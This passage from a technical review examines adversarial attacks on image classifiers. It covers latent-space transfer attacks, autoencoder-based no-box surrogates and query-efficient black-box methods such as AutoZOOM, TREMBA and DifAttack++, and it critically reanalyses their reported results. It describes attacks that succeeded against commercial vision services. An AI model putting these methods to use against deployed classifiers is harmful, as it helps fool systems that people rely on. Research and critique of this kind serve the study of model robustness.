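| ViT-B/16 | 71.3% | 39.4% | 49.5% | 29.4% |
| PiT-B | 91.1% | 65.5% | 72.1% | 43.7% |
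| Visformer-S | 92.1% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| Swin-T | 91.4% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 47.7% |

The reported averages across nine classifiers are 89.9% for Latent Transfer Attack, 83.4% for P2FA, which is named as the best competitor, and 51.1% for DiffAttack. These averages include ResNet-50, on which the attack is white-box. On the eight unseen targets, the averages are 88.7% for Latent Transfer Attack, 82.2% for BFA, 81.3% for P2FA and 45.9% for DiffAttack. BFA was probably the best competitor, because its individual results on all nine classifiers average 83.9%, not the reported 82.7%.

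Latent Transfer Attack's lead comes entirely from the last four targets, where it averages 86.5%, compared with 72.8% for BFA and 68.1% for P2FA. On the four unseen convolutional networks it averages 90.9%, behind BFA at 91.6% and P2FA at 94.5%. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, P2FA again did better than Latent Transfer Attack on all four unseen convolutional networks and worse on the other four targets. This pattern would arise if convolutional networks share fine detail that transformers do not use. Shaar and colleagues offer a related explanation, that many of the competing attacks were designed around the features of convolutional networks.

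With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Latent Transfer Attack averaged 98.4%, 19.1 points above the best competitor, and led or tied on every classifier. With ResNet-152, it led by only 1.8 points overall, 92.4% against 90.6%. Each attack ran with a single random seed, so this smaller lead could be due to chance.

### Larger changes to the image

The comparison may be unfair because the penalty in Latent Transfer Attack does not force the attack to keep to the same budget as the others. The penalty is averaged over all pixel values, so exceeding the budget by an average of 5/255 adds only about 0.2 to the objective. The attack can offset that by cutting the surrogate's probability for the true label by 18%.

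The reported image quality shows that many images exceeded the limit. If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, the peak signal-to-noise ratio cannot fall below 24.05 decibels. The latent attack's images made on ResNet-50 averaged 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 19.7/255. P2FA's images averaged 26.92 decibels, or 11.5/255. The latent attack therefore changed the images about 1.7 times as much as P2FA did. By the first-order formula, this alone would raise the target's loss 1.7 times as much at the same angle. The latent attack's strongest results came from VGG-16, where its changes were also largest, at about 29/255.

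Shaar and colleagues found that average success stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% whether they set ε to 4, 8, 16 or 32/255, and concluded that smaller budgets give similar transfer. More likely, the budget had little influence on the attack, because the reconstruction error alone, about 13/255, was well over the two smaller budgets.

The latent attack's larger perturbations could account for much of its lead on transformers. They do not explain the whole pattern, because a larger change should help against every target, and the latent attack lost to P2FA on convolutional networks. A fair test would scale all the perturbations to the same size, or add only the decoded difference to the original image.

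People could also see that most of the latent attack's images had been altered. In a small study, eight participants judged 19.0% of them to be unmodified, compared with 11.5% for P2FA, 57.0% for DiffAttack and 91.5% for the clean photographs. The changes to many of the attack's images are therefore not slight, even if the content is still recognizable.

### Evidence for the low-frequency explanation

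An image combines low spatial frequencies, which are gradual changes in colour or brightness across large areas, with high ones, which are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. For 100 photographs, Shaar and colleagues subtracted the original image from the attacked one and measured how much of the difference's energy lay at each frequency. The latent attack concentrated its energy at low frequencies more than any competing attack did. In the example they show, its changes also fell mainly on the object in the picture, while those of the pixel attacks spread across the background.

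This supports the claim that the decoder favours coarse changes, but not the claim that coarseness is why the attack transfers, because the attacks differed in size and method as well as in frequency. A more direct experiment would filter the high frequencies out of a pixel attack such as P2FA, rescale the result to its original size, and check whether it transfers better to transformers. DiffAttack also uses a generative model but transferred poorly, so Shaar and colleagues conclude that a generative model is not enough on its own.

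They also ran the attack with some components removed. The table sorts the versions by how much they changed the image, with the root-mean-square change calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios. All versions use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Version | Average success | Change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without an attack | 10.2% | 12.8 |
| Search with penalty and smoothing | 81.9% | 17.9 |
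| Search with smoothing | 82.0% | 18.1 |
| Full attack | 89.9% | 19.7 |
| Search with transformations and smoothing | 90.3% | 20.1 |
| Search with penalty | 96.5% | 24.8 |
| Search alone | 96.8% | 25.9 |
| Search with transformations and penalty | 98.2% | 26.2 |
| Search with transformations | 98.1% | 27.6 |

Success almost always rises with the size of the change to the image. The random transformations help, particularly with smoothing, but they also make the changes larger. The table therefore doesn't show how much each component helps apart from altering the image more.

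The smoothing results do not fit the low-frequency explanation well. Blurring the changes to the code should leave mainly coarse ones, yet it lowered success from 98.2% to 89.9% in the version with transformations and the penalty. Across blur strengths, success fell from 97.8% at the weakest setting tested to 82.3% at the strongest. Shaar and colleagues conclude that strong smoothing removes components the attack needs. Each position in the code covers a block of eight by eight pixels, so the lost components may have been moderately coarse rather than fine. Smoothing also makes the perturbation smaller, which would reduce success whatever its frequency.

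### Results against defences

A purification defence is designed to remove an adversarial perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. A perturbation that is coarse and follows the shapes in the picture should be harder to remove without damaging the picture. Shaar and colleagues tested three such defences. HGD uses a denoising network trained with a classifier's responses, NRP uses a purifying network trained without labels, and DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. They also tested adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which combines a classifier's outputs for many noisy copies of the image.

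| Defence | Latent Transfer Attack | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| HGD | 91.3% | 77.4% (BFA) |
| NRP | 77.3% | 57.7% (BFA) |
| DiffPure | 63.9% | 35.5% (DiffAttack) |
| Randomized smoothing | 64.1% | 40.6% (DiffAttack) |
| Adversarial training | 57.6% | 46.5% (DiffAttack) |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average across the five defences was 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for BFA, the best competitor overall. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the average rose to 87.5%, compared with 53.2% for DiffAttack.

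The gap is wide enough to suggest that perturbations made through a decoder are harder to purify. However, the larger changes to the image would also help the attack, because a defence that removes part of a large perturbation may leave enough of it to change the label. Some of the successes may not be due to the attack. Against adversarial training, all seven competitors scored between 40.9% and 46.5%. Such similar rates for such different attacks may partly reflect images that the defended model would have mislabelled without any attack.

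### Applying the result to surrogates trained on codes

Latent Transfer Attack computes the gradient from a pixel classifier and passes it back through the decoder, which limits the changes the attack can make. With a latent-space surrogate, the gradient comes from g, which has no access to the information the encoder discarded.

The attack's success shows that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce changes that fool many ImageNet classifiers, at least when the changes are large. If it could not, no choice of g would help a latent-space surrogate. But the results do not show that g would find these changes. In the coarse-and-fine example, removing detail helps if c, the agreement between the coarse gradients, stays at 0.5. If g learned less accurate coarse features than the pixel surrogate and c fell to 0.25, g's cosine would be 0.15, below the pixel surrogate's 0.18.

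g may be less accurate than the pixel surrogates because they were trained on ImageNet's large labelled training set, while a latent-space surrogate may have only a few thousand outputs from the target to learn from. However, those outputs come from the target itself, whereas Latent Transfer Attack uses no information about the target. An experiment could compare a pixel surrogate with a classifier trained on codes by using each to attack through the same decoder with the same budget.

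### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

Adversarial training also tends to make a classifier rely less on fine texture, so it is another way to test whether ignoring detail helps an attack transfer. Two recent studies appear to disagree about this.

Awad and colleagues found that robust (adversarially trained) models make better surrogates. Their surrogates were normally and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer). They attacked both versions of eight larger architectures, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a maximum change of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, follows integrated gradients instead of ordinary ones and accumulates momentum across steps.

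In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum found that the best surrogate depends on the target. They ran nine attacks on 181 models in total, with a maximum change of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attack.

The table shows the target models' average accuracy on the attacked ImageNet photographs, so lower numbers mean the attacks transferred better. In the results from Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate is the middle-ranked of their defended models.

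| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.9% | 42.6% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 26.6% | 67.6% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 48.1% | 70.0% |
| Robust | Robust | 13.2% | 67.4% |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets, although the advantage was 35 points in one and less than three in the other. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates were better by six points in the first study and worse by 25 in the second.

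The different budgets may explain this. At 4/255, an attack may fool an ordinary classifier most efficiently by exploiting the fine detail it is sensitive to, which a robust surrogate hardly uses. A budget of 16/255 allows coarse changes large enough to affect most models. The training also differed. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the transfer test, so these models may have kept more in common with ordinary ones than the RobustBench models did. Testing both sets of surrogates at both budgets would help separate these explanations.

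Awad and colleagues used the same architectures for their ordinary and robust surrogates, which better isolates the effect of training, but they used only one attack. Fenaux and colleagues covered many more attacks, targets and defences, but their ordinary and robust surrogates were different networks, and their averages include some attacks that barely worked.

Results for LGV, one of the attacks in the second study, support the idea that surrogate and target need to share features. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect this may undo the surrogate's robust training. With the middle-ranked robust surrogate, LGV raised the error of ordinary ImageNet targets by 30.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 8.2 for all nine attacks.

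Fenaux and colleagues also report that a surrogate's robustness does not correlate with how well its adversarial examples transfer. This is consistent with Awad and colleagues' findings, because it compares defended surrogates only with one another. Fenaux and colleagues ranked their defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each one to attack all the other defended models. The correlation coefficients for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a coefficient's absolute value has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

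A latent-space surrogate, like a robust one, ignores some fine detail, but for a different reason. Adversarial training discourages reliance on features that an attacker can easily change, while the encoder drops whatever contributes little to reconstruction. The encoder is not necessarily robust, as the direct attacks on autoencoders showed. If the resemblance still affects transfer, attacks made on latent-space surrogates should work relatively well against robust targets and, at small perturbation budgets, relatively badly against ordinary ones, but neither study tested this.

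### Flat minima and diverse surrogates

Instead of looking for a single surrogate with the right features, an attacker can look for an image that fools several surrogates and keeps fooling them when it is altered slightly. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a theoretical argument for doing both. They define an adversarial example's risk as its average failure, so the attacker wants the risk to be low. Their main theorem states that, with high probability,

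R_T(x′) ≤ R_S(x′) + [ max R_S(x′ + e) − R_S(x′) ] + D/c₁ + c₂r + s

The left side is the risk over all the targets the attacker might face. R_S is the risk over the attacker's own surrogates, and the part in brackets, the sharpness, is how much that risk can grow when a small change e is added to the image. D measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to adversarial examples that work well on the surrogates. The number r is an upper limit on the risk over the whole family of models the surrogates come from. The constants c₁ and c₂ are linked, and s accounts for the limited sample of surrogates.

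An adversarial example with low sharpness lies at a flat minimum, where the attack succeeds throughout the surrounding region. If the target's boundary is in a slightly different place from the surrogate's, the example should still fall on the wrong side of it. The examples in Katzir and Elovici's experiment, by contrast, lay so close to the boundary that a small shift could make them fail.

The theorem is more useful as a guide than as a guarantee, because the attacker cannot calculate D without access to the targets, and the sampling term s grows with the number of values in the image. For a photograph with 150,528 values, if the small changes have the same radius as the perturbation budget, s falls below 1 only with more than 26,000 surrogates. With fewer, the bound is uninformative for a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

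Zheng and colleagues turn the theory into an attack. Its surrogates are ordinary and adversarially trained versions of convolutional and transformer-like networks, with several snapshots from the training of each. Because it uses both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, the attacker does not have to guess which kind the target resembles. For each surrogate, the attack finds the small change that most weakens the current adversarial example, then updates the example so that it succeeds despite that change. Zheng and colleagues report significant improvements over 23 earlier attacks.

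In the same framework, random transformations like those in Latent Transfer Attack imitate a more varied set of surrogates with little computation. A latent-space surrogate could also add variety, because its encoder learned to reconstruct images instead of classifying them. But variety reduces D only if it makes the surrogates' weaknesses more like the targets', so a classifier trained on latent codes would help only if some of the changes that fool it also fool the targets.

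## How the attack changes with access to the target

An attacker needs the target's outputs to train a latent-space surrogate, but can then use the surrogate to attack any number of images without further queries. Related attacks assume anything from no access to the target to thousands of queries per image. The purpose for which they use autoencoders and low-dimensional codes depends on what queries the attacker can make.

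### No queries

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, consider an attacker who cannot query the target and has neither its training data nor a pretrained model. They call this the no-box setting. The attacker has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image to be attacked, and trains a new surrogate for each attack.

An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorizes them. Even with standard remedies such as data augmentation, VGG and ResNet classifiers correctly labelled only 68.49% and 63.65% of new images from the same two classes, when guessing would give about 50%. A plain autoencoder overfits less because it has to reproduce a whole picture, but its training doesn't encourage it to distinguish the classes. Li and colleagues therefore tried three other training schemes.

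In the rotation scheme, the autoencoder receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to output the upright version. In the jigsaw scheme, it receives an image cut into four shuffled tiles and has to put them back in order. Both minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖ D(E(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ ‖²

where T is the rotation or the shuffle and n is the number of images. Neither scheme needs labels, but both force the network to learn something about how the content of a picture fits together.

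The prototype scheme uses the labels. The attacker picks one image from each class, r₀ and r₁, and trains the autoencoder to output the one that matches the input's class y:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖ D(E(xᵢ)) − r(yᵢ) ‖²

If the classes are dogs and cats, the network should turn every dog picture into the same chosen dog picture, the prototype for that class. To do this, it must distinguish dogs from cats, so its codes have to contain class information that a plain autoencoder's codes may lack. It also has more to learn from each image than a single label would provide, because it must produce a complete picture. Labelling new images by whichever prototype the output was closer to gave 73.12% accuracy, better than either ordinary classifier.

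An autoencoder has no class scores to attack, so Li and colleagues build them from distances:

p(y | x) = exp( −λ‖D(E(x)) − r(y)‖² ) / Σⱼ exp( −λ‖D(E(x)) − r(j)‖² )

Iterated FGSM then changes the image over 200 steps to lower the probability of the correct class. In the other two schemes, the image itself replaces the correct prototype. Another 100 steps use ILA, which pushes a network's internal responses as far as possible in a direction the first stage found. Here, ILA acts directly on the latent code, which is the encoder's output.

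The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 attacked photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The results at the smaller budget come from the supplement by Li and colleagues. In the version with 20 decoders, each decoder has its own pair of prototypes.

| Surrogate | Maximum change 0.1 | Maximum change 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.55% | 87.55% |
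| Classifier trained on 20 images | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Plain autoencoder | 57.78% | 65.13% |
| Jigsaw autoencoder | 46.04% | 54.41% |
| Rotation autoencoder | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Prototype autoencoder, one decoder | 33.94% | 45.73% |
| Prototype autoencoder, 20 decoders | 31.26% | 43.11% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | 36.26% | 39.24% |

At the larger budget, autoencoders trained on 20 images did better than a ResNet-50 classifier pretrained on 1.2 million images on seven of the eight targets. The exception was ResNet-152, which is closely related to ResNet-50. At the smaller budget, the pretrained model did better on average. The comparison may favour the autoencoders, because the attack on the pretrained model appears to have used iterated FGSM without ILA.

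Both budgets are large. A change of 0.1 is 25.5/255, about 1.6 times the 16/255 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), two of the four reviewers questioned whether people would notice such changes, and another pointed out the missing error bars and the sharp drop in performance at 0.08. Some of the attacked images have moiré-like patterns, according to the paper's supplement.

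Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial celebrity-recognition service from Clarifai, training each surrogate on ten face photographs of two people. The service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% when the maximum change was 0.1, and to 33.67% when it was 0.08. Attacks created using ArcFace, a face recognition model trained on millions of images, reduced accuracy to 14.29% and 21.85% at the same limits. The autoencoders again came close to a pretrained model at the larger limit and fell behind at the smaller one. These results apply to the service as it was in 2020.

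### Adversarial pixel restoration

Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, dropped the need for labels. They also train an autoencoder on at most 20 images, using the rotation or jigsaw task, but add a form of adversarial training. At each step, they change the image by up to 2/255 in the direction that most increases the restoration error, which gives x′. They then update the autoencoder's weights to reduce

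‖D(E(T(x′))) − x‖² + ‖D(E(T(x))) − x‖² + ‖E(T(x′)) − E(T(x))‖²

The first two terms train the network to restore the altered and unaltered images. In the third term, E is the output of an intermediate encoder layer, which should be similar for both images. The attack changes an image to increase the restoration error.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on seven of Li and colleagues' eight targets, with the same images and a maximum change of 0.1. Average accuracy fell to 24.81% with the jigsaw task, compared with 43.71% for the earlier jigsaw autoencoder. Even the prototype scheme with labels left accuracy higher, at 29.29%. Adding the new training to the prototype scheme reduced accuracy further, to 22.84%.

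The advantage was smaller on four vision transformers. Attacks from the unlabelled autoencoders left average accuracy at 41.08% with rotation and 43.37% with jigsaw, compared with 41.23% for the old prototype scheme. Malik and colleagues say their unlabelled method does better than the old labelled one on both kinds of network, but on transformers only the rotation version did, by 0.15 percentage points.

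The autoencoder can be trained without photographs. One trained on 79,000 unlabelled paintings with the jigsaw task reduced the seven targets' accuracy to 33.42%. Training on paintings without the adversarial step reduced it to 44.07%. Malik and colleagues connect the gain to a flatter loss surface, meaning that small changes to the autoencoder's weights have little effect on its error. Zheng and colleagues look for a related kind of flatness, but theirs concerns changes to the attacked image.

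An attacker could train the encoder of a latent-space surrogate in the same way, since the method needs neither labels nor queries. The method's success suggests that transfer may depend on both an encoder's reconstruction error and its resistance to small changes, but these experiments did not put a separate classifier on top of the codes.

A limited search found no successor from 2025 or 2026 that trains small autoencoders without querying the target. Recent work has instead examined what query-free attackers are assumed to know. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods often rely on the target's training dataset or number of classes, which an outsider may not know. The pretrained ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' comparison has this advantage because it was trained on the same data as every target.

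It is also less natural now to assume that the attacker has no pretrained model. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), which studies attackers who can query the target, assumes they can download models from several domains and collect about 1,000 images. The images need not match the target's task. In one experiment, the attacker uses images of faces to attack a bird species classifier.

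### Class scores and a smaller search space

*DifAttack++* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) states that capable commercial classifiers generally return scores along with labels. When the attacker has scores, the main problem is the number of directions to try.

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, use an autoencoder to reduce that number. They train it on unlabelled images, keep only the decoder, and build the attacked image as

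x′ = x + D(δ)

where δ is a short vector that the attacker adjusts. The decoder's output is the perturbation itself, not the difference between two decoded images. To find out how to change δ, the attacker draws a random direction u of length 1, takes a small step β along it and compares the loss before and after:

ĝ = b · [ L(x + D(δ + βu)) − L(x + D(δ)) ] / β · u

Here b is a scaling constant, and L also penalizes the size of the perturbation. Each estimate takes two queries regardless of the length of δ, but a single random direction captures less of the gradient when δ has more dimensions. Under standard assumptions, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of dimensions searched. On ImageNet, δ had about 3,100 values, 1.15% as many as the image.

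Tu and colleagues made targeted attacks on 50 photographs classified by Inception-v3. AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them, after an average of 13,525 queries. ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, succeeded on 76% and took 2.2 million queries. Because ZOO searched an equally small space, most of this difference must come from AutoZOOM's new way of estimating gradients, not from its autoencoder.

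On ImageNet, the autoencoder itself contributed little. When Tu and colleagues replaced the decoder with bilinear resizing, which stretches a small image to full size by blending neighbouring values, the attack took 14,229 queries, only 5% more than with the autoencoder. Reducing the search space mattered much more, since the attack could not succeed within 200,000 queries without any reduction. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder helped more, cutting the average from 813 queries to 332 at one setting of the distortion penalty.

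### An embedding trained to fool known classifiers

TREMBA, the method of Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, uses short codes too, but trains the decoder for a different task. The attacker first needs some known classifiers. An encoder and decoder learn to turn an image x into a perturbation

δ = ε · tanh( D(E(x)) )

that makes those classifiers mislabel x + δ. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays within the budget. For an untargeted attack, training minimizes

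max( F_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x + δ), −κ )

where F_j is the known classifier's raw score for class j, y is the true class and κ is the margin at which training stops pushing. Strictly speaking, this network is not an autoencoder, because it never learns to rebuild its input.

To attack an unknown target, the attacker starts from the code E(x) and draws 20 random codes around it. Each code gives a perturbed image, which the attacker sends to the target. The attacker then moves the starting code towards the codes that gave a lower loss and repeats the process. This search method, natural evolution strategies (NES), also works on pixels instead of codes, which provides a baseline.

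Huang and Zhang trained TREMBA on 49,000 ImageNet photographs to fool four classifiers, then tested it on four others with a maximum change of 8/255. When they tried to make the targets label photographs as a tench, a kind of fish, TREMBA succeeded on 96.4% to 99.2% of them, with an average of 853 to 1,210 queries. NES on pixels succeeded on 93.9% to 97.8% but took more than 10,000 queries. AutoZOOM succeeded on only 25.8% to 32.0%.

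AutoZOOM's success rate is much lower than the 100% that Tu and colleagues reported, probably in part because their attack had no fixed limit on how much any pixel could change. Huang and Zhang also removed its strategy for choosing how many directions to sample. Their query averages count some of the failures at the limit of 50,000 queries, which makes them higher than the averages for successful attacks alone. On VGG-19, AutoZOOM averaged 40,195 queries by their count, but about 12,600 for the attacks that succeeded.

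When Huang and Zhang shortened AutoZOOM's latent code to 512 numbers, its success rate in untargeted attacks fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72%. A short code limits the changes an attacker can make, so it helps only if the changes still available affect the target. TREMBA learns such changes from other classifiers. For example, its perturbations for the tench class contain patterns like fish scales.

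A latent-space surrogate's autoencoder, like AutoZOOM's, learns only to reconstruct images. This was less of a handicap for AutoZOOM against defended models than against ordinary ones. With the same perturbation limit of 8/255, AutoZOOM fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier 38.75% of the time, compared with 29.72% for NES on pixels and 49.59% for TREMBA. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM's low-frequency perturbations work better against defended models than ordinary ones. One would expect this pattern if a decoder, like a robust surrogate, steers the attack away from fine detail.

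For targeted attacks, TREMBA needs a separate trained network for each target class. Huang and Zhang's test on Google Cloud Vision used only ten images, with a maximum change of 0.05. TREMBA changed the top label of nine images, with an average of eight queries. NES changed seven, with an average of 245 queries, and AutoZOOM changed two, with an average of 410. Such a service can give one picture several correct labels, so a new top label is not always a mistake.

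### Separating adversarial from visual features

DifAttack++ (Liu et al., revised March 2026) splits the latent code into a visual feature (v), meant to determine what the picture looks like, and an adversarial feature (a), meant to determine how classifiers label it. It uses two autoencoders, one for ordinary images and one for adversarial examples that the attacker makes with PGD on known classifiers.

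During training, the attacker swaps features between an original image and its adversarial version. Combining the original's visual feature with the adversarial version's adversarial feature should produce an image that looks like the original but fools all the known classifiers. The opposite combination should look like the adversarial version but receive the correct label. Both autoencoders must also reconstruct their own inputs.

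To attack a new image x, the attacker keeps its visual feature v fixed and submits

x′ = Π( D\*( v, a\*(x + δ) ) )

where D\* is the decoder trained on adversarial examples, a\* extracts the adversarial feature, and Π clips the result to within the budget. The search therefore takes place in δ, a low-resolution pattern of pixel changes that the attacker stretches to full size. Liu and colleagues chose pixels because they make the size of a change easier to control. The latent space acts as a filter, turning whatever pattern the search tries into a change that is more likely to mislead a classifier.

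One version starts the search from random noise, and the other starts from a perturbation made by a transfer attack on the known classifiers. The table compares both versions with the other score-based methods. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries. Huang and Zhang attacked VGG-19 with a maximum change of 12.75/255 and up to 50,000 queries, while Liu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 with a maximum change of 12/255 and up to 10,000 queries.

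| Attack | Target | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES on pixels | VGG-19 | 100%, 651 | 99.0%, 6,364 |
| AutoZOOM | VGG-19 | 99.7%, 1,743 | 51.0%, 30,032 |
| TREMBA | VGG-19 | 100%, 8 | 99.7%, 285 |
| NES on pixels | VGG-16 | 98.0%, 1,068 | 47.7%, 8,328 |
| DifAttack (2024) | VGG-16 | 100%, 123 | 100%, 2,246 |
| DifAttack++, random start | VGG-16 | 100%, 44 | 100%, 1,348 |
| DifAttack++, transfer start | VGG-16 | 100%, 11 | 100%, 432 |

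Liu and colleagues did not include TREMBA in their comparison. Six years earlier, TREMBA had needed slightly fewer queries than their method on a similar network, though with a slightly larger budget. The two tests are too different to show which method is better, so it is unclear how much the later design improves on TREMBA, if at all.

The source of DifAttack++'s improvement over DifAttack is clearer on harder targets. In targeted attacks on ResNet-101, DifAttack++ raised the success rate from 62.5% to 94.0% and cut average queries from 6,680 to 1,460. With a random start, it reached only 69.0% and needed 6,419 queries, so the transfer attack accounts for most of the gain. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the latent space mattered more. Using separate autoencoders for ordinary and adversarial images cut average queries from 3,850 to 1,669, and adding the transfer start cut them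 to 705.

The median number of queries for untargeted attacks with a transfer start was one for all eight ImageNet targets, so the attacker's first image usually worked. Even with a random start, the median was one for three of them. In a separate test without a pixel limit, Liu and colleagues added very slight noise to the adversarial feature, and the share of images mislabelled jumped to nearly 100%. This suggests that the decoder has learned to add a misleading pattern to almost any image, much as TREMBA's does. Decoding images without search or added noise, as in the plain reconstruction baseline, would show how much of the success comes from the decoder alone.

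### When the target's classes are unknown

A surrogate trained on a public dataset may have different classes from the target. Its gradients then show how to move an image away from labels the target does not use. DifAttack++ needs class labels to train its autoencoders, but with a random start it does not use a surrogate's gradients during the attack, so the training classes need not match the target's.

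Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ImageNet and attacked versions of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. They used images from Food101, a set of food photographs, and from ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles, after removing the ObjectNet classes that also appear in ImageNet. They also attacked Imagga, a commercial tagging service with over 3,000 categories and undisclosed training data, using at most 500 queries per image. The last column gives the method with the highest success rate, excluding the earlier DifAttack, with ties broken by fewest queries.

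| Target and attack | DifAttack++, random start | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Food101, untargeted | 100%, 59 queries | 100%, 312 (NAttack) |
| Food101, targeted | 90.0%, 2,942 | 84.0%, 4,545 (SignH) |
| ObjectNet, untargeted | 100%, 204 | 100%, 556 (NAttack) |
| ObjectNet, targeted | 57.5%, 5,825 | 49.5%, 7,166 (SignH) |
| Imagga, untargeted | 86.7%, 92 | 76.7%, 192 (NAttack) |
| Imagga, targeted | 72.7%, 163 | 63.6%, 212 (SignH) |

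The targeted attack on Imagga is easier than usual because it only has to move the second-highest tag to the top. The untargeted attack has to remove all of the top three tags.

Liu and colleagues attribute these results to training the latent space to reconstruct images. They expect such a space to transfer to unfamiliar datasets better than features that only describe perturbations. A latent-space surrogate would share this advantage. It also learns its classes from the target's outputs, so the attacker does not need to know them in advance. With thousands of classes, however, a few thousand queries would provide very few examples of each.

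### Bayesian optimization

The score-based attacks above use a batch of queries mainly to choose the next step. Bayesian optimization instead combines all the results so far in a statistical model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* tests budgets of under 200 queries per image. Its model is a Gaussian process that predicts the attack's score

h(δ) = max_{k≠y} log F_k(x + Uδ) − log F_y(x + Uδ)

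where F_k is the probability the target gives to class k, y is the true class, and U enlarges the short vector δ to image size and clips it to the budget. The attack succeeds when h rises above zero. A score of −1 means that the most likely wrong class has about 37% of the true class's probability.

The attacker starts with the scores of five random perturbations. From these, the Gaussian process predicts a score for every untried δ, along with the uncertainty of the prediction, on the assumption that similar perturbations have similar scores. The next query is the one with the greatest expected improvement,

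EI(δ) = E[ max( h(δ) − h\*, 0 ) ]

where h\* is the best score so far. Suppose h\* is −1. One candidate has a predicted score of −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has −1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Their expected improvements are about 0.001 and 0.20. The attacker tries the second, because its true score could be much better than predicted. After each query, the attacker updates the model and chooses again.

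The method becomes much less effective as the number of dimensions grows, so δ must have few coordinates. For ImageNet, it had between 48 and 972. An autoencoder could enlarge δ to full size, and the researchers compared several enlargement methods on MNIST. For their main experiments they chose nearest-neighbour enlargement, which repeats each value over a block of pixels. As with bilinear resizing in AutoZOOM, a short description of the perturbation can be useful without being learned from images.

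Unlike a latent-space surrogate, this Gaussian process does not imitate the classifier, and the attacker needs a new one for each image. Papernot and colleagues query the target on new images to improve their copy of its decision boundaries, while Bayesian optimization uses its queries to find the best perturbation and reveals little about the rest of the classifier.

The better choice depends partly on how many images the attacker wants to alter. At 200 queries per image, altering 25 images takes 5,000 queries, which the attacker could instead use to train a surrogate. The attacker could also combine the two methods by using a latent-space surrogate to supply the classifier loss that Cheng and colleagues use as the starting point for their Gaussian process.

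### Labels only

Bayesian optimization still works in principle when the target returns only labels, and *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* adapts it to this setting. But until the first success, every query gives the same result, so the surrogate model can only learn which regions to avoid.

Most label-only attacks start with an image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the original. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) showed how to estimate a useful direction at the decision boundary from labels alone. It uses the same kind of average over random changes that Latent Geometric Chords applies to codes.

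Latent-HSJA, from *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022), applies HopSkipJump to the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic images. The attacker needs two pictures: the source image to disguise, and an image that the target already gives the desired label. For a face classifier, these could be photographs of two people. The attacker finds codes w_src and w_trg from which the generator reproduces each picture, a step known as GAN inversion. Starting at w_trg, the attack moves the code towards w_src and keeps only changes that preserve the desired label:

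minimize ‖w − w_src‖ while F(G(w)) = t

where G is the generator, F is the target's label and t is the desired one. If the search works, the final picture looks like the first person, but the classifier labels it as the second.

The latent space keeps the intermediate pictures realistic. Blending two faces in pixel space produces a double exposure, while moving between their latent codes changes features such as the shape of the face. Latent-HSJA has no perturbation budget, so its results are not comparable with those of attacks that have one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the more standard label-only setting, with a fixed limit on the perturbation. Because Latent-HSJA starts from an image that already has the desired label, the usual success rate is much less informative than how closely the final picture resembles the source.

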